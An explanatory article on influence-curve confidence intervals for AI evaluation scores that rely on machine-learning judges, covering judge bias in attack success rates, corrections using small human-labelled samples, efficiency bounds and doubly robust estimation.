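# Influence-curve confidence intervals for AI evaluation scores adjusted by machine learning

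## Why do ordinary error bars fail on adjusted scores?

An influence-curve confidence interval is a margin of error for a statistic that depends on a fitted model. Its theory comes from semiparametric statistics, which studies how well one can estimate a single number, such as an average, while assuming very little about the rest of the data. Statisticians developed much of this theory for studies with missing records. AI evaluation has the same problem on a larger scale. Evaluators can generate hundreds of thousands of outputs but can pay people to read only a few hundred, so they use a machine-learning model to estimate the scores of the rest.

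To score a model, an evaluator picks a set of prompts, runs the model on them, labels each output as a success or a failure, and averages the labels. When the prompts are attempts to make the model misbehave, researchers call the average an attack success rate. The prompts are only a sample of those the evaluator could have used, so a careful report adds an error bar. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of jailbreak prompts (prompts built to get around a model's safety training) that the model refused. The ordinary formula for an error bar accounts for the random variation that comes from sampling prompts, but it assumes that every label is correct.

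### Where a learned model enters the score

The learned model most often does the labelling. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. To judge whether an attack had worked, 39 of the papers used a trained classifier, 35 used a language model and 13 used human annotators (some used several methods). AI companies have little choice but to use a model, because they have too many outputs for people to label. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations and regenerated the last reply to estimate how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and took all their misbehaviour labels from GPT-5 Thinking, prompted as a grader. They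 note that the procedures behind their rates "may be imperfect".

A learned model can also substitute predictions for missing human labels. People label a small sample, and the model predicts the remaining labels from cheaper information. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes this method in general form and allows any predictive model. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates users' mean satisfaction with 68,371 chatbot responses from a 10% sample of the users' ratings, a language model's score for each response, and features of the content.

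Scores may also need reweighting, because the tasks in a benchmark seldom occur in the proportions that matter to the reader. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) describes two coding agents that solved 79.2% and 78.8% of the 500 tasks in a version of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems. The first agent solved more of the released tasks, but if every software repository should count equally, each task needs a new weight and the order may change. These weights can be found by counting when there are only a few repositories, but they have to come from a fitted model when two populations differ in many features at once. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) fits a density ratio, which estimates how much more common each kind of case is in the target population than in the sample.

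*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) combines these methods in one system. A language model scores every response, a regression uses the scores to predict a more expensive label, and weights adjust data logged from one chatbot so that it can be used to evaluate another.

### Terms and notation

An estimand is the exact quantity a score is meant to estimate, such as the share of responses that people would call harmful when a model answers a defined set of prompts. Evaluators need to state it because the same outputs can be used to estimate different quantities. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average production traffic. A rate that is accurate for those prompts may be badly wrong as a forecast of ordinary use.

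The classifier or language model that labels outputs in place of people is the judge. The remaining notation is as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | the human label, treated as the truth: 1 if harmful, 0 if not |
| S | the judge's label, or its numerical score |
| X | features of the output, such as its topic, its length or the attack behind it |
| R | 1 if a human labelled the output, 0 if not |
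| π | the labelling probability, the chance that R = 1 |
| θ | the estimand, here the average of Y over the population |
| q₁ | the judge's sensitivity: the share of truly harmful outputs that it flags |
| q₀ | the judge's specificity: the share of truly harmless outputs that it passes |

The evaluator has X and S for every output, but Y only where R = 1. The outputs with both labels form the human-labelled sample.

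A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that should produce intervals containing θ in 95% of repetitions of the whole evaluation. The percentage that actually contain θ is the procedure's coverage. Researchers measure coverage by simulating or resampling many datasets for which they know θ, computing an interval from each, and counting the intervals that contain it. An evaluator with only one interval can't tell whether the procedure's coverage is 95% or 20%.

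### A judge that is right nine times in ten

Suppose a model produced 10,000 responses and 5% of them are truly harmful. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The evaluator picks 500 responses at random for people to label, so π is 0.05 for every response.

These figures are realistic. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a way to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, checked its judge against blinded human annotators on 500 responses. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 responses that the annotators labeled unsafe and passed 271 of the 314 they labeled safe, giving a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 86%. In all 43 false alarms, the model had clearly refused and then discussed the subject harmlessly, for instance by explaining why the request was dangerous.

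In the example, 500 responses are harmful and 9,500 are not. The judge flags 450 of the harmful ones. It also flags 10% of the harmless ones, which is 950. The judged rate is therefore 1,400 in 10,000, or 14%, and about two thirds of the flags are false alarms. The ordinary 95% interval for a proportion p̂ from N outputs is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / N )

With p̂ = 0.14 and N = 10,000, the standard error is 0.0035 and the interval runs from about 13.3% to 14.7%. The true rate of 5% is about 26 standard errors below the estimate.

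Collecting more responses makes matters worse. The error of a judged score has two parts:

p̂ − θ = (p̂ − p) + (p − θ)

Here p is the rate at which the judge would flag outputs if it labeled the whole population. The first part, sampling error, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The second part, the judge's bias, does not depend on N. The ordinary interval accounts for only the first. With 100 responses, the interval is so wide (typically about 7% to 21%) that it still contains the true 5% roughly one time in four. With 1,000 responses it almost never does, and with 100,000 it narrows to 13.8% to 14.2%.

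### When the bias inflates a score and when it deflates it

The size of the bias follows from splitting the judge's flags into correct and incorrect ones. A harmful output draws a flag with probability q₁, a harmless one with probability 1 − q₀, so

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Subtracting θ from both sides gives

bias = p − θ = (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) − (1 − q₁)θ

The first term is the share of all outputs that are false alarms, and the second is the share that are misses. In the example they are 9.5% and 0.5%, which leaves a bias of 9 percentage points. A judged score is too high when false alarms outnumber misses and too low when misses outnumber false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the true rate at which the two balance:

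θ* = (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁)

The judge inflates a model's score when the model's true accuracy is below θ* and deflates it when true accuracy is above θ*. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, which puts θ* at 75%. For the judge in the running example, θ* is 50%.

Safety failures are usually rare, so the judge's errors inflate most judged failure rates. This bias does not fade as the model improves. A model with no harmful responses would still get a judged rate of 10%, the judge's false-alarm rate. Progress also looks smaller than it is, because p changes by only q₀ + q₁ − 1 = 0.8 points for each point of change in θ. A developer who cut the harmful rate in half, from 5% to 2.5%, would see the judged rate fall from 14% to 12%.

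*SARSteer* relies on this kind of reasoning when it treats its judged attack success rates as upper bounds on the true ones. With the error rates from its human check, the balance point is about 89%, so the bound holds for attacks that succeed less often than that, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same across test conditions.

Rare failures do not guarantee inflation, though. Wan and colleagues ran several judges over the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under GCG, an attack that appends a machine-optimised string to each request. One author labelled every response by hand and counted 48 (4.6%) as harmful. The table lists the judges' errors alongside that count and gives the ordinary interval for each judged rate, calculated with the formula above.

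| Judge | Misses | False alarms | Judged rate | Ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% | 5.0% to 8.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% | 4.8% to 7.7% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% | 2.1% to 4.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% | 4.2% to 7.0% |

The HarmBench classifier deflates the score even at this low rate, because it misses almost half of the harmful responses and raises few false alarms. OpenAI Moderation has the most errors of the four, and catches only 13 of the 48 harmful responses. Yet its interval is the only one that contains the human figure, since its 45 false alarms happen to make up for its 35 misses. An interval that lands on the right number is therefore weak evidence of a good judge. (Wan and colleagues call their labels an explicit reference and decline to call them ground truth. A second annotator might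 have counted differently.)

When a judge gives numerical scores, its error pattern depends on the cutoff. Wan and colleagues took one language model's ratings on a 1-to-5 scale and found a harmful rate of 4.6% when they counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful, but 1.3% when they counted only the top rating, a convention in some of the papers they reviewed. If the evaluator averages the scores without a cutoff, the bias is the average of S minus the average of Y, and the two need not be on the same scale.

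### Coverage in real comparisons

Landesberg and Narayan tested ordinary intervals of this sort on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. The 95% intervals around uncorrected judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs. The "true" values came from GPT-5 rather than human labels, so the result shows that a cheap judge failed to match an expensive one.

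In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used real human preferences from the same website. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rival models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each rival had between 414 and 494 comparisons. In each of 1,000 random splits, they kept the human labels for 10% of the comparisons, hid the rest, and computed 90% intervals. The uncorrected interval had 0% coverage in three of the six pairings of judge and rival: GPT-4o-mini on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both judges on Qwen3-235B. For GPT-5.2 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, coverage was nearly perfect because the judge's errors in the two directions roughly cancelled.

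The extremes are partly due to the design. Any two of the random splits share most of their comparisons, so the judged win rate hardly changes between them, and the interval tends to contain the true rate every time or miss it every time. Chen and colleagues found a smoother version of the same pattern in simulations with fresh data. For judges with equal sensitivity and specificity, the uncorrected interval came near its stated coverage when the true rate was 50%, where such a judge's false positives and false negatives balance on average, and fell far short at other rates.

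The ordinary interval is still valid for p, the rate at which this particular judge flags outputs, and some reports word their results as that kind of rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns "would be graded as violating" the company's harassment policy. How far that is from the rate of real violations depends on the grader. At a specificity of 99.99%, false alarms alone would be about 10 per 100,000, and OpenAI cautions that its labels may lack precision for rare behaviours. Checking the forecast after release does not show how close it is to the real rate if the same grader measures both the forecast and realised rates. Williams and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.91 on a logarithmic scale) between forecast and realised rates across 60 combinations of behaviour and model. This is good evidence about their simulation,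 but a grader with a steady bias could produce the same agreement.

### What a repair has to do

The 500 human labels in the running example give a valid interval without the judge. People would call about 25 of those 500 responses harmful, and the ordinary formula then gives 3.1% to 6.9%. This interval is centered near the true rate, but it is almost three times as wide as the judge's and doesn't use the other 9,500 responses.

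Measuring the judge's bias on the 500 responses and subtracting it from the judged rate makes the estimate right on average, but the old error bar of ±0.7 points is still too narrow. On average the judge flags 70 of the 500 responses where people flag 25, a difference of 9 points, so the corrected rate is 14% minus 9 points, or 5%. Because the correction comes from only 500 responses, it has a standard error of about 1.4 points. An interval of ±0.7 points around the corrected score would contain the true rate only about 40% of the time.

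A valid interval must therefore include the error of the adjustment as well as sampling error. When the adjustment is a single subtraction, textbook algebra is enough, and Chen and colleagues found that several corrections brought coverage back to about the stated level or above it. Adjusting models are often much harder to analyse. An evaluator may predict the human label from the judge's score and dozens of features, using a neural network or whichever of several methods did best on held-out data, and no standard formula describes how such a model's errors affect the final score. Can the interval still be repaired while treating the model as a black box, and what must the evaluator then assume about which outputs people labelled and whether the judge makes the same mistakes on the unlabelled ones?

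## What is an influence curve, and how does it give an interval?

The ordinary error bar works because a plain score is an average, and statisticians know how the error of an average behaves. An adjusted score isn't a plain average of human labels, but in large samples its error usually behaves like an average of other values, one for each output. The influence curve is the function that gives those values, and an evaluator can apply the textbook error-bar formula to them.

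### The sample mean

Suppose people label all N outputs and the score is the average label, Ȳ. Its error is

Ȳ − θ = (1/N) Σ (Yᵢ − θ)

so each output adds (Yᵢ − θ)/N to the error. The function Y − θ is the influence curve of the sample mean. If the true harmful rate is 5%, a harmful output has an influence of 0.95 and a harmless one has an influence of −0.05. In a sample of 100 outputs with 5 harmful ones, one more harmful output would raise the rate to 6 in 101, or 5.94%. That rise of 0.94 points is 0.95 divided by 101. One more harmless output would lower the rate by only 0.05 points.

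The influence values average zero over the whole population, because the 5% of outputs at 0.95 balance the 95% at −0.05. Their variance is θ(1 − θ), so the ordinary interval for a proportion is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the influence values, divided by √N. Written this way, the formula also works for scores that are not simple averages.

### Parameters as functions of a distribution

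To find the influence curve of another score, statisticians treat the estimand as a function of the data's distribution. Fisher and Kennedy (2018), in *Visually Communicating and Teaching Intuition for Influence Functions*, write it as T(P), where T is a rule that takes a probability distribution P and returns one number. The mean is such a rule, and so is the ratio of two models' failure rates. Applying T to the true distribution gives the estimand, and applying it to the observed sample gives a natural estimate.

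The influence curve is a derivative of T. Replace a small fraction ε of the population with copies of a single observation o, recompute T, and divide the change by ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the result approaches

φ(o) = d/dε T( (1 − ε)P + ε δₒ ) at ε = 0

where δₒ is the distribution that puts all its probability on o. For the mean, the mixed population has an average of (1 − ε)θ + εy. The slope of that line is y − θ, the same curve as before.

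A less simple case is the judge's precision ψ, the share of its flags that people would agree with. This is a ratio: the share of outputs that are both flagged and harmful, divided by the share p that are flagged. In the running example it is 4.5% over 14%, or 0.321. Differentiating the ratio gives

φ = S(Y − ψ) / p

An output that the judge did not flag has S = 0 and therefore no influence on precision. A flagged output has an influence of 4.85 if it is harmful and −2.30 if it is harmless. (Many authors say "influence function" instead of "influence curve". *Incremental Intervention Effects in Studies with Dropout and Many Timepoints* (2019), a statistics paper on incomplete studies, notes that writers often use the terms interchangeably.)

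### From influence values to an interval

An estimator θ̂ is asymptotically linear if

θ̂ − θ = (1/N) Σ φ(Oᵢ) + remainder

Here Oᵢ is everything the evaluator recorded about output i, φ has mean zero and finite variance, and the remainder shrinks faster than 1/√N. The average of the influence values shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a remainder that shrank no faster would never become a negligible part of the total error, however many outputs the evaluator collected.

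Precision shows why the remainder is usually small. If p̂ is the observed share of flagged outputs, the error of the estimated precision is exactly

ψ̂ − ψ = (1/p̂) × average of S(Y − ψ)

The influence curve has the true p where this expression has p̂. The remainder is therefore the difference between 1/p̂ and 1/p, multiplied by the average of S(Y − ψ). Both factors are sampling errors of order 1/√N, so their product is of order 1/N. With 10,000 outputs, 1/√N is 0.01 and 1/N is 0.0001.

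The central limit theorem covers the part that remains. It holds that the average of many independent values with a finite variance is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of the individual values. The estimate's error is therefore approximately normal, with mean zero and variance Var(φ)/N, and the 95% interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 × sd(φ) / √N

The evaluator replaces the unknown quantities in φ with estimates, computes one influence value per output, and takes their standard deviation. If people had labelled all 10,000 responses in the running example, the influence values for precision would have a standard deviation of 1.25, and the interval would be 32.1% plus or minus 2.4 points.

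A symmetric interval for a rate near zero can extend below zero. Chen and colleagues avoid this by computing their intervals on the log-odds scale and converting the endpoints back. By the chain rule, the influence curve of the log odds is φ divided by θ(1 − θ).

### The curve when most human labels are missing

Most outputs in a judged evaluation have no human label, so the evaluator has to predict it from X and S. Let m(X, S) be the share of outputs with given features and a given judge score that people would call harmful. If the evaluator chose the human-labelled sample at random, m is the same among labelled and unlabelled outputs, so the labelled ones can be used to estimate it. The estimand is then the average of m over all outputs:

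θ = E[ m(X, S) ]

The running example has no features beyond the judge's label, so m takes only two values. For flagged responses, m is the judge's precision, 0.321. For unflagged responses, m is about 0.0058, because 50 of the 8,600 are harmful. Weighting these values by the shares of flagged and unflagged responses, 14% and 86%, gives the true rate of 5%.

The influence curve measures how θ changes when we add a small amount ε of one kind of record to the population. If the added record has no human label, it makes outputs of its kind slightly more common but adds no information about how often they are harmful. The average of m moves towards the prediction for that record, and the slope of θ with respect to ε is m(X, S) − θ.

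A record with a human label changes the mix of outputs in the same way, but it also changes m for its own kind. Let f be the share of all outputs that belong to this kind. The labelled ones among them make up a share πf of the population, so adding ε of a record with label Y moves their average by ε(Y − m)/(πf). This kind counts for a share f of θ, so θ moves by ε(Y − m)/π. The f cancels. Adding the record also alters the labelling probability slightly, but θ does not depend on that. Putting the two effects together gives

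φ = m(X, S) − θ + (R/π)(Y − m(X, S))

Chen and colleagues derive this formula more generally for a labelling probability that does not depend on the output. They consider every smooth way the distribution could change and separate each change into three parts: which outputs get a human label, how often the judge gives each label, and how human labels relate to the judge's. The first part does not affect θ, and they check that φ gives the correct slope for the other two. They also give a version that takes X into account and lets π vary between outputs.

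### Why the human labels repair the predictions

Call m(X, S) − θ the prediction term and (R/π)(Y − m(X, S)) the correction term. Setting the average influence to zero and solving for θ gives the estimate

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ [ m(Xᵢ, Sᵢ) + (Rᵢ/π)(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ, Sᵢ)) ]

The evaluator averages the predictions over all the outputs, then adds the predictions' average error, estimated from the outputs that people checked. Each checked output is weighted by 1/π, where π is the probability that a person checks it, so that the checked outputs represent the whole population. With π = 0.05, each checked output represents twenty. If π differs between kinds of output, the kinds that are less likely to be checked get larger weights.

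Suppose the evaluator has a poor model, which predicts a 50% chance of harm for flagged responses and 2% for unflagged ones. The predictions average 8.7%, well above the true 5%. Among the human-labelled responses, though, the labels fall short of the predictions by 3.7 points on average, and adding that shortfall gives 5%. The same cancellation happens for any fixed m, because

E[m] + E[Y − m] = E[Y]

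The predictions can therefore come from a black box. If people label a random sample and the labelling probability π is known, errors in a fixed m do not bias the estimate. This result does not cover cases where the evaluator fits m to the same data or has to estimate π.

### The interval for the running example

The formula gives six possible influence values for the 10,000 responses. The table lists each value with the number of responses expected to have it and their share of the total variance.

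| Response | Expected number | Influence value | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human label, flagged | 1,330 | 0.27 | 1.4% |
| No human label, not flagged | 8,170 | −0.04 | 0.2% |
| Human label harmful, flagged | 22.5 | 13.84 | 59.7% |
| Human label harmless, flagged | 47.5 | −6.16 | 24.9% |
| Human label harmful, not flagged | 2.5 | 19.84 | 13.6% |
| Human label harmless, not flagged | 427.5 | −0.16 | 0.2% |

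For a flagged response that a person calls harmful, the prediction term is 0.321 − 0.05 = 0.271 and the correction term is 20 × (1 − 0.321) = 13.57, for a total of 13.84. The variance across all 10,000 responses is 0.722, so the standard deviation is 0.85. Dividing by √10,000 gives a standard error of 0.0085, or 0.85 percentage points. The 95% interval is 5% plus or minus 1.7 points, or about 3.3% to 6.7%.

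The 500 human labels alone give an interval of plus or minus 1.9 points. Without the judge, the evaluator would need about 660 human labels to get the narrower interval, so the judge saves about 160. The saving is modest for a judge that is right nine times in ten. Most of its flags are false alarms, so its label accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the human labels.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled responses. If the evaluator judged a million responses but still had only 500 human labels, the standard error would fall only from 0.85 to 0.84 points. More human labels would help, and so would a better judge or informative features, since either would bring m's predictions closer to the labels. The table also shows that harmful, unflagged responses account for 14% of the variance, even though the evaluator can expect only two or three of them among the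 human-labelled responses.

### The efficiency bound

Any fixed m gives a valid influence curve, so the evaluator can ask which one gives the narrowest interval. Rearranging the formula helps:

φ = (Y − θ) + (R/π − 1)(Y − m)

Y − θ is the influence curve the evaluator would have if people labelled everything. The rest is the noise added by labelling only some of the outputs. Its size depends on the luck of the draw (R/π − 1, which averages zero) and on how badly m predicts the label. When π is the same for every output, the variance is

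Var(φ) = θ(1 − θ) + ((1 − π)/π) × E[(Y − m)²]

The best m is the true share of harmful outputs of each kind, because it has the smallest mean squared error. The next table applies this formula to four choices of m in the running example, assuming each response goes to a person independently with probability 5%.

| m for flagged and unflagged responses | Average prediction | Mean squared error of m | Standard error |
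|---|---|---|---|
| 0.321 and 0.0058 (the true shares) | 5.0% | 0.036 | 0.85 points |
| 0.5 and 0.02 (the poor model) | 8.7% | 0.040 | 0.90 points |
| 0.05 for both (ignoring the judge) | 5.0% | 0.048 | 0.97 points |
| 1 and 0 (the judge's own label) | 14.0% | 0.100 | 1.40 points |

All four choices of m give an estimate that is right on average. The poor model loses little precision even though its average prediction is far off. Using the judge's own label as m gives a less precise estimate than using no judge, because it treats every flag as certain harm. Subtracting the judge's average error from the judged rate is equivalent to using the label as m, while other corrections use a different m.

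The influence curve with the smallest variance is the efficient influence curve, and its variance divided by N is the efficiency bound. The algebra above compares only estimators of one form, but the general theory extends the result to other forms. In Fisher and Kennedy's statement of it, which assumes nothing about the shape of P, no estimator can have a mean squared error uniformly below Var(φ)/N. *Incremental Intervention Effects in Studies with Dropout and Many Timepoints* describes this as the nonparametric counterpart of the Cramér–Rao bound, the classical lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimator.

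The word "uniformly" is needed because an evaluator who always reports 5%, without looking at data, has no error when the truth is 5%. *Semiparametric Inference and Models* (Bickel, Klaassen and colleagues, 2005) describes two theorems that deal with such cases. The convolution theorem covers only regular estimators, meaning those whose large-sample error behaves the same way when the true distribution changes slightly. In large samples, the error of any regular estimator is distributed like the efficient estimator's error plus independent noise. The local asymptotic minimax theorem covers all estimators and compares their worst-case errors over a small range of possible truths, a standard by which the evaluator who always reports 5% does badly.

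One estimand can have several influence curves because an influence curve has to give the right slope only for changes in the distribution that the assumptions allow. Nabi (2026), in *Semiparametric Efficiency Theory as Differential Calculus on a Space of Probability Distributions*, compares this to a walker who can move only on a flat floor. The arrows (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) predict the same slope in every direction the walker can take, because they differ only in the third coordinate, which measures height. The efficient curve has no component outside the allowed changes, like the arrow that lies flat on the floor.

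In the missing-label problem, the leftover part is the term (R/π − 1)(m − m′), which is added to the influence curve when some other prediction m′ is used in place of the true m. When π is known, this term is noise from the random choice of which outputs go to a person. It contains no information about how many outputs are harmful, and it can only widen the interval.

The bound depends on what the evaluator records and assumes. Recording an informative feature lowers it, and so does making a stronger assumption. For example, an evaluator who knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly could reach a standard error of 0.43 points from the 10,000 judge labels alone, but in practice those rates are estimated from the same few hundred human labels. Knowing π does not lower the bound. Bickel and colleagues credit Charles Stein with first noticing, in 1956, that not knowing part of a distribution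 sometimes does not raise the bound.

### History before machine learning

The calculus began with von Mises (1947), in *On the Asymptotic Distribution of Differentiable Statistical Functions*. He treated a statistic as a function of the data's distribution and expanded it around the true distribution, as one expands an ordinary function in a Taylor series. The textbook chapter *Functional Delta Method* presents the expansion and explains why its simplest version doesn't guarantee a small remainder: it takes a derivative in a fixed direction, but the direction from the true distribution to the sample changes as the sample grows. Later work solved this problem with stronger definitions of a derivative. Boos and Serfling (1980), in *A Note on Differentials and the CLT and LIL for Statistical Functions*, adapted von Mises's approach so that it led directly to a central limit theorem for the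 estimation error.

The name comes from robust statistics, the study of estimators that still work when some of the data are bad. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) analysed what he called "essentially the first derivative of an estimator viewed as functional" to find out how far a few stray observations could move an estimate. The sample mean does poorly by this standard, because the influence Y − θ grows without limit as Y moves away from θ. An observation pulls the median up or down by the same amount however far away it lies. Machine-learning researchers use a relative of Hampel's curve to estimate how a model would change if one training example were missing, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes. This explains the model's behaviour but does not give an interval for its score.

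Hampel's curve described the stability of a given estimator. Research on semiparametric models, which arose in fields such as economics, epidemiology and astronomy, studied how accurate any estimator could be. The standard treatise is *Efficient and Adaptive Estimation for Semiparametric Models* by Bickel, Klaassen and colleagues (1998, reprinted from 1993). In a later overview, Bickel and colleagues explain that they organised the theory around lower bounds because a statistician cannot otherwise tell whether an estimator wastes data.

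Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994), in *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*, applied this theory to missing data. They studied regressions in which some explanatory variables were missing for some of the subjects, either by design or by accident. They proposed a class of estimators that weight each complete record by the inverse of its probability of being complete, and showed that the best member of the class attains the efficiency bound. Earlier estimators turned out to be equivalent in large samples to members of the same class, usually inefficient ones. Bang and Robins (2005) credit this paper and a 1998 successor with the "augmented" form of the weighted estimator. For a judged score, that form is

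θ̂ = (1/N) Σ [ (Rᵢ/π)Yᵢ + (1 − Rᵢ/π) m(Xᵢ, Sᵢ) ]

which is the estimate from the running example with its terms in a different order. The weighted human labels would be enough for an unbiased estimate, and the augmentation uses predictions to reduce its variance.

The 1994 result by Robins and colleagues requires three conditions. Whether a record is complete may depend on what the analyst observed but not on the missing values. Every record's probability of being complete must stay above some positive minimum. That probability must also be known or follow a parametric model, meaning a formula with a fixed number of unknown coefficients. An evaluator who draws the human-labelled sample at random knows the probability and meets all three conditions. But the optimal estimator also depends on m, which is unknown, and an evaluator today would probably fit m with a neural network or another method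 that is not parametric in this sense.

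## Why can machine learning be used without spoiling the interval?

The influence curve for a partly labelled sample contains two functions that an evaluator may not know: m, the true share of outputs of each kind that are harmful, and π, the labelling probability. The evaluator estimates m with a model m̂ fitted to the human labels, and sometimes estimates π with a model π̂ fitted to the record of which outputs people labelled. Both models have errors that affect the score. The interval stays valid if these errors bias the score only through their product and that product is small.

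### Averaging the predictions

The simplest estimate averages the fitted predictions over all N outputs:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ m̂(Xᵢ, Sᵢ)

Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate. If the evaluator fitted m̂ on separate data, the estimate's bias is the average prediction error, E[m̂ − m].

The plug-in estimate works well in the running example because m takes only two values and the evaluator can estimate each by counting. When m depends on many features, a flexible model must predict the label of an unusual output from outputs that are only roughly similar, so its predictions are too high for some kinds of output and too low for others. Evaluators usually tune such a model to predict individual labels well, which means accepting some systematic error to reduce random error. This is the wrong choice for estimating an average over 10,000 outputs, because averaging largely cancels random errors but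 not necessarily systematic ones.

Kennedy (2022), in *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning*, observes that with a plug-in estimate, estimating one number is about as hard as estimating a whole function. Suppose the function m has s derivatives and depends on d features, and let n be the number of human labels. The best achievable error in estimating m then shrinks like n^(−1/(2 + d/s)). With 50 features and 5 derivatives, this rate is n^(−1/12), so halving the error takes 4,096 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for an ordinary standard error.

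The next table shows how a slowly shrinking bias affects coverage. It assumes that the plug-in estimate has a bias of 1 point with 500 human labels, shrinking like n^(−1/3), which is much faster than in Kennedy's example. The standard errors are the efficient ones from the running example, and people label 5% of the outputs throughout.

| Human labels | All outputs | Bias | Standard error | Coverage of a 95% interval |
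|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10,000 | 1.00 points | 0.85 points | 78% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.46 points | 0.27 points | 59% |
| 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.22 points | 0.085 points | 28% |

More data make the interval worse, as they do with an uncorrected judge. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) reject the plug-in estimate for judged ratings because a fitted predictor generally converges too slowly to support a valid interval.

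### The error of the one-step estimator

The one-step estimator starts from the plug-in estimate and adds the average of its estimated influence curve. For the missing-label problem the result is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ ĥ(Oᵢ), where ĥ = m̂ + (R/π̂)(Y − m̂)

This is the estimate from the last section with fitted models in place of the true functions. Let h be the same expression with the true m and π, so that h − θ is the efficient influence curve. Kennedy splits the estimator's error into three terms, which here are as follows.

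- Sampling term: (1/N) Σ h(Oᵢ) − θ
- Overfitting term: (1/N) Σ [ĥ(Oᵢ) − h(Oᵢ)] − E[ĥ − h]
- Remainder: E[ĥ] − θ

E is the average over new outputs with the fitted models held fixed. The sampling term is the average of the true influence values, and the usual interval correctly accounts for its variation. The interval therefore works if the overfitting term and the remainder are both small compared with 1/√N.

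The remainder takes a few lines of algebra. Among outputs with the same X and S, people label a share π. If the choice of outputs does not depend on Y in any further way, the labelled ones are harmful at the rate m. The average of R(Y − m̂) for this kind of output is therefore π(m − m̂), and

E[ĥ] = E[ m̂ + (π/π̂)(m − m̂) ]

Subtracting θ = E[m] gives

remainder = E[ ((π − π̂)/π̂) (m − m̂) ]

In the remainder, the relative error of the labelling model multiplies the error of the predictor, so the remainder is zero if either error is zero for every output.

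### When evaluators randomise the labelling

If the evaluators chose at random which outputs to send to people and recorded each output's probability of being selected, they can use the true π, and the remainder is exactly zero at any sample size, however bad the predictor is. The probabilities can differ between outputs. For example, an evaluator might send people half of the flagged responses and 2% of the others.

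A poor predictor still makes the estimate less precise. The poor model in the last section raised the standard error from 0.85 to 0.90 points. The evaluator does not need to know how poor the model is, because the standard deviation of the estimated influence values already includes the extra noise.

### When evaluators have to learn the labelling probabilities

Often nobody randomised which outputs received human labels. The labels may come from user reports, or annotators may have skipped some outputs. Guerdan and colleagues mention crowdworkers who opt out of rating highly sensitive content. The evaluator then has to estimate the labelling probability from data, giving π̂, and the remainder is no longer zero.

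Suppose π̂ is off by 10% of its value and m̂ is off by 0.05. The remainder is then at most 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or half a percentage point. It reaches that size only if the product of the two errors has the same sign for every output, for example if π̂ and m̂ are either both too high or both too low each time. If the errors are unrelated and those of π̂ average about zero, the remainder is close to zero.

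Averaging the predictions alone could give a bias of 5 points, and weighting the human labels by 1/π̂ without a predictor could give a bias of 10% of the score. For a benchmark accuracy of 50%, that is also 5 points, so combining the two models cuts the possible bias by a factor of ten, to half a point. For a harmful rate of 5%, however, 10% of the score is only half a point, so a predictor that is off by 0.05 gives no extra protection against errors in the labelling probabilities.

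In general, if π̂ never falls below some floor ε, Kennedy bounds the remainder by

|remainder| ≤ (1/ε) × ‖π̂ − π‖ × ‖m̂ − m‖

where ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square error over outputs. The floor matters because human labels are scarce. When π is about 5%, an absolute error of half a percentage point in π̂ is already a relative error of 10%.

For the interval to be valid in large samples, the product of the two errors must shrink faster than 1/√N. This happens if each error shrinks faster than N^(−1/4). In the running example, a bias of 0.5 points against a standard error of 0.85 reduces coverage from 95% to about 91%. The standard error shrinks like 1/√N, so if the bias shrank only at that rate, coverage would stay at about 91% however large the sample. The table shows what happens when the evaluator collects ten times as many outputs and labels, depending on how the models improve.

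| How each model's error changes | Bias | Standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 0.50 points | 0.27 points | 54% |
| Shrinks like N^(−1/4) | 0.16 points | 0.27 points | 91% |
| Shrinks like N^(−0.3) | 0.13 points | 0.27 points | 92% |

If both models' errors shrink at exactly N^(−1/4), the bias shrinks at the same rate as the standard error, and a larger sample does not restore coverage. One model may converge more slowly than N^(−1/4) if the other converges fast enough to compensate, a property that *On Doubly Robust Inference for Double Machine Learning in Semiparametric Regression* (2021) calls rate double robustness.

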